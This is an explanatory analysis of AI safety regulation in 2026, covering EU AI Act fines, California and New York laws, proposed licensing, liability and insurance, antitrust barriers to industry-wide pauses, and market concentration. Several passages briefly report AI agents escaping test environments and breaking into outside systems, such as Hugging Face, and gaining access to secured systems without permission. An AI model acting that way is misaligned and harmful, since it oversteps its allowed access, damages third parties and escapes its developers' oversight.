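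The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can run its own evaluations of a model and demand access to it, including the source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. The evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

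The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the rules, withholding access to a model or giving misleading information. When it sets the amount, it must consider any commitments the company has made under a code of practice, which gives companies a reason to sign one.

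In the two-firm game, if only one company skips safety, its revenue is 60, so its maximum fine is 1.8. The company gains 20 from skipping safety if it pays no damages. The fine would have to be 11 times as high to cancel that gain, even if the Commission caught every offender.

This comparison is only illustrative, because the gain of 20 is an invented number and a real company could face repeated fines and lawsuits. Anthropic's accounts allow a more realistic comparison. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, so a fine decided in 2026 could not exceed about $138 million, less than its average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A fine decided in 2027 could reach about $1 billion based on revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone. Anthropic's six-week delay might cost it about $780 million in sales. If a company expected to save that much by breaking the rules, a $1 billion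 fine would deter it only if the chance of punishment were above 78 percent.

Being shut out of a market would usually cost a company more than a fine. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a quarter of the careless company's sales in the two-firm game were in the EU, losing them would cost it 15, more than eight times the fine. With the fine, the penalties would total 16.8, still less than the gain of 20 from skipping safety. If a third of its sales were in the EU, the penalties would total 21.8 and exceed the gain. The company would also keep losing sales for as long as the model was off the market, and careful rivals could take its customers.

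The listed penalty for ignoring a Commission request is another fine of up to 3 percent, so a company could in theory pay and carry on selling. But banks and cloud companies would probably not want to keep using a model that the Commission had told its maker to withdraw.

### The first inquiries under the AI Act

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October it was looking into the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the break-ins raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

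Some lawyers think the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says this broad reading could lead to the first court battles over the Act. If the companies won, they could run dangerous tests without having to meet the Act's duties, even though the worst incidents of 2026 happened in tests.

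On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and which had occurred in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A duty to report incidents therefore works best alongside a duty to search test records for them, which Anthropic did voluntarily.

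Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned the sale and use of AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The fine can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Grok gained users while it was making such images, so customers were unlikely to correct this harm.

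### State laws and the White House Accord

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

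SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking their published promises, which should make those promises more credible. But each company writes its own promises, so it can lower its legal risk by promising less, and Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their more ambitious policies in separate documents. The penalty is also small. California can demand at most $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes at its third-quarter pace.

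New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office to oversee them.

| Instrument | Companies covered | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Makers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
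| California SB 53 | Developers using more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed it | September 2026 | None |

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than SB 53 by requiring yearly independent audits. With an audit, outsiders can learn whether a company follows its own framework without having to trust the company's word. How well this works depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment in which some factories got a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund and subject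 to spot checks. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass, and the factories they audited polluted less. AI safety is harder to measure than pollution, but lawmakers could copy the method of assigning and paying auditors.

Under California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the state would license private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified company would gain a defence if someone sued it over harm the model caused. In the two-firm game, the bill would reduce *L*, the share of the harm a company pays for, to near zero for any company with a certificate. This is harmless if only careful companies can get certificates, but a careless company that got one would lose its main reason to be careful. Certifiers that compete for customers might be tempted to lower their standards, much as Boeing's influence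 over its own inspectors weakened the checks on the 737 MAX.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. DeepSeek and Mistral did not sign. The signatories agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, so it does not change the payoffs in the two-firm game. It could still help if companies mainly fear being the only careful one, because each now has some reason to expect the others to be careful. Published audits would strengthen that expectation.

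### Federal pre-emption

The federal government could override the state laws, which is called pre-emption. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. The White House also lobbied directly against a Utah bill with duties much like California's, calling it "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). But only Congress can pass a law that clearly overrides the states, and it had not done so by early December 2026.

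The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It would require audits, incident reports and risk assessments from developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), these duties increase with a company's size. The original version would also have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in these areas.

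Trahan changed her approach after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Her outline of 19 November would override weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in place (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump could veto any resulting bill.

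If the federal law is a ceiling, it would protect companies from 50 different sets of rules, but it would also stop Illinois from requiring more than Congress does. If it is a floor, states could add stricter rules, and a company that sells nationwide would probably follow those of the strictest large state. Either version would bind every American competitor equally, so a careful company wouldn't lose sales to a domestic rival that could ignore the rules.

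### Approval or licensing by an agency

Several bills would let the government stop a model instead of just fining its maker. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an overview by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the boldest, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September. It would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research and to get into secured systems without permission. OpenAI's agents had already gained such access in July, so the bill's effect would depend heavily on how many criteria a model has to meet.

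Requiring approval before a model is sold changes a company's incentives more than a fine does, because a company that skips the safety work can't sell the model. Critics such as David Sacks object that approval would be slow and let China catch up. If each review took six months and American companies finished a new model every few months, they would often have a better model awaiting approval than the one on sale. An agency would also have to judge dangers that nobody knows how to measure well.

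Lawmakers could reduce the delay by letting companies proceed unless the agency objects within a set time, as American law does for the first human trials of a drug. They could also let the government stop a model only in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Companies would not have to wait for approval, but the secretary would depend on the bill's audits and incident reports to recognise the danger in time.

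An emergency power can also fail to cover the cases that prompted it. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order would owe up to $20 million a day. After a week, the total could exceed the largest possible EU fine on Anthropic's 2025 revenue. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied.

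### Liability with compulsory insurance

Under liability laws, companies would decide for themselves how to be safe and pay for the harm if they fail. Two bills described by Crowell & Moring, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' operators and developers. In the two-firm game, companies become careful once they expect to pay for two thirds of the harm.

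But no company can pay more than it owns. Suppose the expected harm of 30 in the game comes from a one in ten chance of a disaster costing 300. A company with assets of 150 can pay at most half of that, so it still gains by skipping safety. Compulsory insurance covering more than 50 on top of its assets would raise the share paid above two thirds, but this removes the gain only if the insurer charges careless companies more.

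Anthropic has said that catastrophic losses may be uninsurable. Insurers have no claims history for such disasters, and they can also go bankrupt. A law requiring full cover for every possible catastrophe could therefore work as a ban, while a low coverage limit would leave the largest dangers unpriced.

Nuclear insurance offers a partial solution. American reactor operators must buy a fixed amount of private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, they all contribute to a shared fund. Together, the insurance and the fund provide about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care how its competitors run their reactors. AI companies already share some of the damage to the industry's reputation, and a common fund would make them share the financial cost of accidents too. But nuclear operators aren't liable for damage beyond what the fund covers, so the public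 bears the rest of the risk.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed higher damages in smaller cases to make up for catastrophes that nobody could pay for. Suppose that for every 1,000 accidents costing $10 million each, there is one catastrophe costing $100 billion, of which the company could pay only $20 billion. Spreading the missing $80 billion over the smaller accidents adds $80 million to each, so the court would award $90 million instead of $10 million. The company would then face the full expected cost before any catastrophe happens. But judges would have to estimate the ratio of small accidents to catastrophes, and the evidence for any such estimate is very weak.

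Insurance and higher damages seem most useful for harms that are frequent enough to measure, such as break-ins by AI agents. They can add some pressure to prevent a disaster that could happen only once, but they can't replace a power to stop it.

### Agreements to slow down

If each company would slow down as long as the others did, they could agree to slow down together. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone. More than 1,200 had signed when Axios published *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

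Amodei made a similar case in September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and then cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company needed a rival's cooperation for that step, but coordinating the pace is harder, partly because it may be illegal.

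The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) considers a scheme in which a company that finds a dangerous capability tells its rivals and all of them pause. Felstead thinks this could be the most useful safety measure available, but a court could easily see it as an agreement to limit output. Legal uncertainty alone may deter companies from cooperating on safety. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models they had already released, and Felstead suspects this was because they feared regulators' attention.

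The two-firm game shows why a court might be suspicious. When *L* is one half, an agreement to be careful raises each company's profit from 35 to 40. The companies would be coordinating, releasing products later and earning more, like members of a cartel. But their agreement would also prevent 60 in harm to outsiders, which a court would see only if it looked beyond the companies' customers.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, first passed in 1984 under another name, treats joint research more leniently under antitrust law but excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review. Congress could also exempt exchanges of information from antitrust law, as it did for cyber threats in 2015. Regulators could act sooner by replacing the guidelines on cooperation between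 competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, or by reviewing particular agreements in advance. Felstead's longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), notes that Anthropic has asked for such guidance.

Even a legal agreement might not hold, because a company could secretly continue training or Chinese developers might not take part. The embedded evaluators could help detect secret training, since they would see what a company is running. Axios reports that American companies and officials fear losing the lead to China, whose open-weight models are catching up. This is a more serious problem for a long pause than for a short one. If the leading American companies are months ahead, they can pause for a few weeks without losing their lead, but not for several years.

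Governments could avoid the antitrust problem by ordering the pause themselves, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other. Until then, a company may still slow down alone, as Anthropic did in November, and hope that others follow.

### Whether safety rules protect the largest companies

Rules that make companies safer can also shield them from new competitors, which is the basis of Sacks's charge that Anthropic wants regulatory capture. If compliance cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 4 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year and 0.03 percent for Anthropic at its third-quarter pace.

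Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, provides some evidence that regulation can favor large companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied how websites use outside technology companies, such as advertising providers. Soon after the law took effect in 2018, websites used 15 percent fewer of these companies, and the market became 17 percent more concentrated. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones such as Google.

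The American AI laws include size thresholds meant to prevent this. A startup below 10²⁶ operations or $500 million in revenue is exempt from most or all of their duties. The AI Kill Switch Act would also apply only above a training cost of $100 million. A newcomer would have to spend that much on computing before the bill applied to it, so compliance costs can hardly be its main obstacle.

The industry's own cost estimates are weak evidence about these laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also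 covers state AI laws of every kind. The group's head, Matt Schruers, argued in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most. The frontier laws largely exempt small developers, though his argument may hold for laws on children's safety or on how businesses use AI.

Thresholds based on training compute can miss dangerous models. R1 answered every harmful request in one early test, but DeepSeek's published figures imply that the company used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train the underlying model, well below even the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A lower threshold would cover such models but burden more small companies. A threshold based on tested capabilities would match the danger better, but it would require testing the models first.

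Pre-market approval would favour established companies more than reporting duties do, because an established company could keep selling its approved models while a newcomer with no revenue waited for its first approval. An agency could reduce this advantage by charging small companies lower fees and reviewing their models within a fixed time.

Mistral's objection to concentration is about power as well as costs. It argues that a few companies shouldn't decide in private what is safe for everyone, and that open models let outsiders check those companies. Licensing could make it impossible to release such models, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A regulator would have to stop a dangerous open model before its release, while it could withdraw a closed one later. This is a good reason to treat open models more strictly, but doing so would also remove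 one of the few checks on the largest companies. Audits by people the companies don't choose would replace part of that check.

Others see an advantage in having few companies. A regulator with 36 evaluators can learn much more about each of five developers than about each of 500. With fewer competitors, an agreement on pace would also be easier to reach and verify, and most models of AI races predict less danger. But regulators find it hard to punish a company that everyone depends on. Congress, for example, exempted two versions of Boeing's 737 MAX from a safety deadline. If European hospitals and banks relied on two AI suppliers, the Commission would hesitate to exclude either one from the market, which is the penalty companies have most reason to fear.

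### The case for relying on the market

Sacks and the Cato Institute's Londono prefer to leave more to the companies. The Trump administration has called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Their case doesn't depend on AI companies being selfless, because companies know their models better than officials do and can change a safeguard in days, whereas Congress may take years to correct a bad rule. A mistaken rule also affects every company at once, as the early airbag standard did, while competitors trying different methods can learn from each other's failures.

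Existing law would still apply. A company that lies about its safety tests commits fraud, and victims can sue for negligence. Supporters of the market can also point out that Anthropic, which has the best safety grade, has the most revenue, and that Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training in 2026 without an order from a regulator.

These arguments are most convincing for failures that hurt the buyer, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files. The customer can complain, sue or change supplier. Hugging Face, by contrast, was not taking part in OpenAI's test, so it could not have protected itself by choosing a safer supplier and could only sue afterwards. The pauses of 2026 show that companies sometimes restrain themselves, but each company chose when to stop and restart.
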